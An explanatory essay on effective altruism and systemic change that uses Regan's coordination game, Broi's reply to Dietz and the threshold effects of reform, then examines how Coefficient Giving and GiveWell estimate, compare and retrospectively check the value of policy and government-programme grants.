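| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses A | 2 | 0 |
| Alice chooses B | 0 | 1 |

The philosopher Donald Regan used this coordination game in 1980 to criticise act-utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if no available alternative would have better consequences. If both players choose B, each has done the best thing possible given the other's choice, but together they have done half the good they could have done.

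Alexander Dietz applied the game to effective altruism. Option B might be giving to recommended charities, and option A might be backing a political campaign that succeeds only if everyone supports it. Dietz thinks people have collective obligations as well as individual ones. On his view, Alice should ask what she and Bob ought to do together, and do her part if Bob is likely to do his.

In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi replies that asking this question never helps. Alice has no reason to choose A if she doubts that Bob will, and if she trusts him to, she already has a reason to choose it because it does more good. In this game, A is the better choice whenever she thinks Bob is more than one third likely to choose it. Donors can also talk to each other, and anyone who wants to do the most good has a reason to start talking. Like Berkey, Broi finds nothing in the movement's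 principles that rules out reform.

He also doubts that donors often face this game. Dietz's example was Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, which already had a great deal of money. Nobody knew how much more would decide the election, so each extra gift would have raised her chances a little, and many gifts would have raised them roughly in proportion.

Broi's reply works well for two people who trust each other. Coordinating 400 strangers is harder, because somebody has to find them, persuade them and check that enough have agreed. A donor can reasonably pay for this work, but only if somebody first notices that a joint effort would be worthwhile.

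### Always picking the easiest gains

Broi thinks effective altruists' methods may lead them to overlook change that comes all at once. They usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that the more money a problem already receives, the less the next dollar achieves. They therefore look for the cheapest remaining way to do good. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the movement's researchers, compares this to prospecting for gold, where the first people to arrive can pick nuggets off the ground. His example is mass vaccination, which was extremely cost-effective until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it. Broi answers that there may be much more gold deep underground, which people would reach only if they all started digging instead of collecting nuggets.

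He illustrates this by changing one number in Dietz's game, so that Alice and Bob achieve 0.6 instead of nothing when they choose differently:

| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses A | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice chooses B | 0.6 | 1 |

Option B now has diminishing returns, achieving 0.6 with one donor and 1 with two. Option A is a reform that achieves 2, but only if both donors fund it. If Alice goes first and takes the largest immediate gain, she chooses B, because A would add nothing yet. Bob then chooses B too, because it would add 0.4 and A would still add nothing. Together they achieve 1 instead of 2, although neither miscalculated.

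If such reforms exist, donors should sometimes save their money until they have enough, and agree on a project before anyone starts spending. Broi notes that taking the easy gains first may make a reform harder if the people who use a charity's clinic stop demanding a better public one.

Broi does not claim to have found a reform of this kind that the movement has missed. He notes that the assumption of diminishing returns may hold when nobody knows where a threshold is. Suppose donors think there is a 40 per cent chance that 200 families are enough to end a custom, a further 20 per cent chance that it will take 400, and that ending it is worth 1,000 units. Before the campaign starts, the first 200 donations have an expected value of 2 units each and the next 200 have an expected value of 1, so returns diminish.

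If 200 families join and nothing happens, however, the chance that 400 will be enough is one in three (20 out of the remaining 60 per cent), and the next 200 donations are worth about 1.7 units each. An evaluator who relied on past results would see 200 donations with no benefit and stop. Donors can therefore value change that comes all at once one donation at a time, if they use the chance of success instead of past returns.

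### How funders estimate policy grants

Large funders already work this way. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, makes rough calculations of each grant's benefits and costs. Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* explains that some rest on an organisation's track record, and others on its plan for achieving its goal and how likely staff think it is to succeed. Staff often make an optimistic and a pessimistic version.

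Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 10 per cent chance of bringing forward a safety law by five years, and the law would save 400 lives a year. The campaign saves 200 lives in expectation, at $5,000 each. If the chance is 3 per cent, it saves 60 lives, at almost $17,000 each. The campaign may be better or much worse value than malaria medicine, depending on its chance of success, which nobody can look up.

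The calculation treats the campaign as a single project, which avoids having to judge each donation separately. It also fits Coefficient Giving's aim of moving money between causes until the last dollar does about the same good in each. Staff following that rule could miss a reform that needs a large sum, unless they consider the whole sum at once.

Experts disagree about such numbers. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving reports that it and GiveWell each estimated the value of a sample of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates were 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for direct aid, and about three times as high for its own grants, which include more policy work and research. In a similar exercise in 2022, its estimates for its own grants were 1.27 times as high.

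Coefficient Giving cannot say exactly why, but it notes that policy grants require judgement calls about success rates, and that GiveWell may be more sceptical of them. It now gives both sets of researchers equal weight and multiplies GiveWell's estimates by a single factor of 1.6 to convert them into its own units. This made GiveWell's recommendations look better and helped to justify the $175 million. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the later increase as a one-off surge.

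GiveWell has funded advocacy too. In 2017 it recommended $1.3 million for the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, which worked for bans on the most dangerous pesticides in India and Nepal. In 2019 Nepal banned two pesticides that accounted for about 55 per cent of its pesticide suicides. GiveWell's *Public Health Regulation Update* (2021) estimates that the bans will prevent hundreds of deaths a year, and that the grant did substantially more good than the same money would have done at GiveWell's top charities. The estimate of the grant's value depends on how well Nepal enforces the bans, which pesticides people use instead, and how much the centre contributed.

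### Checking the estimates against results

GiveWell has begun to compare its cost-effectiveness estimates with what its grants achieved. *Looking Back to Give Better* reports that a programme paying Nigerian parents to have their children vaccinated was about twice as cost-effective as expected, because it reached twice as many children. Net distributions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did about as well as expected. But only about a third as many people as expected were using chlorine dispensers in a $65 million water programme, and GiveWell did not renew its funding. Estimates for direct aid can be wrong by a factor of two or three, but evaluators can discover this and redirect the funding.

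Grants that help governments run their own health programmes are harder to check. They fall between direct aid and advocacy, and are part of a wider shift at GiveWell, which sent 71 per cent of its 2025 funds to programmes other than its top charities. GiveWell (2026) looked back at five of these grants. The table gives their value as multiples of GiveWell's benchmark. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered only opportunities worth at least 8 times the benchmark.

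| Programme | Estimate at the time | Estimate in hindsight | Middle half of likely values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and folic acid for children, India | 12 | 8 | 3 to 15 |
| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | 5 | 9 | 2 to 13 |
| HIV and syphilis tests, Liberia | 14 | 12 | 3 to 18 |
| Malaria vaccine, Ghana, Kenya and Malawi | 12 | 14 | 12 to 16 |
| Deworming, India | None | 8 | 2 to 16 |

The two sets of estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because GiveWell updated only the costs and its judgement of how many more people the programmes had reached. It kept its original assumptions about how much each treatment improves health, and mostly had to guess how many people would have received the treatment anyway.

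In India, surveys commissioned by the charity Evidence Action found that the share of children taking enough iron supplements rose from 28 to 61 per cent in two years. Government figures showed a rise from 57 to 74 per cent. GiveWell could not explain the difference. It still estimates that a new $7.8 million grant to extend the work to two more states will raise coverage by about 7 percentage points and prevent more than 500,000 cases of anaemia a year.

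In Tanzania, the share of clinics with the recommended pneumonia drug rose from about 48 to 90 per cent, while stocks of a diarrhoea treatment outside the grant fell. This suggests that the grant helped, but the government was already trying to improve supplies of the pneumonia drug, and it may have worried less about the other treatment because clinics could use a substitute. GiveWell now plans to spend less time on detailed models of such grants and more on an organisation's track record and its relationship with the government.

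Estimates for advocacy have been tested even less. Coefficient Giving's exercise with GiveWell compared two sets of judgements with each other, not with the grants' results. Coefficient Giving's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* reports that its staff looked in 2013 for systematic research on the returns to policy philanthropy and did not expect to find any.

Funders could at least test their probabilities. Suppose a funder records in advance that it gives each of 50 campaigns a 10 per cent chance of success. If that estimate is right, the funder should see about five successes. If a sceptic's estimate of one in 30 is right, five or more successes would occur only about one time in 40, so the results could show whose estimate was closer. The funder would still have to judge whether each law would have passed without its money, and it might have to wait ten years for the answers.
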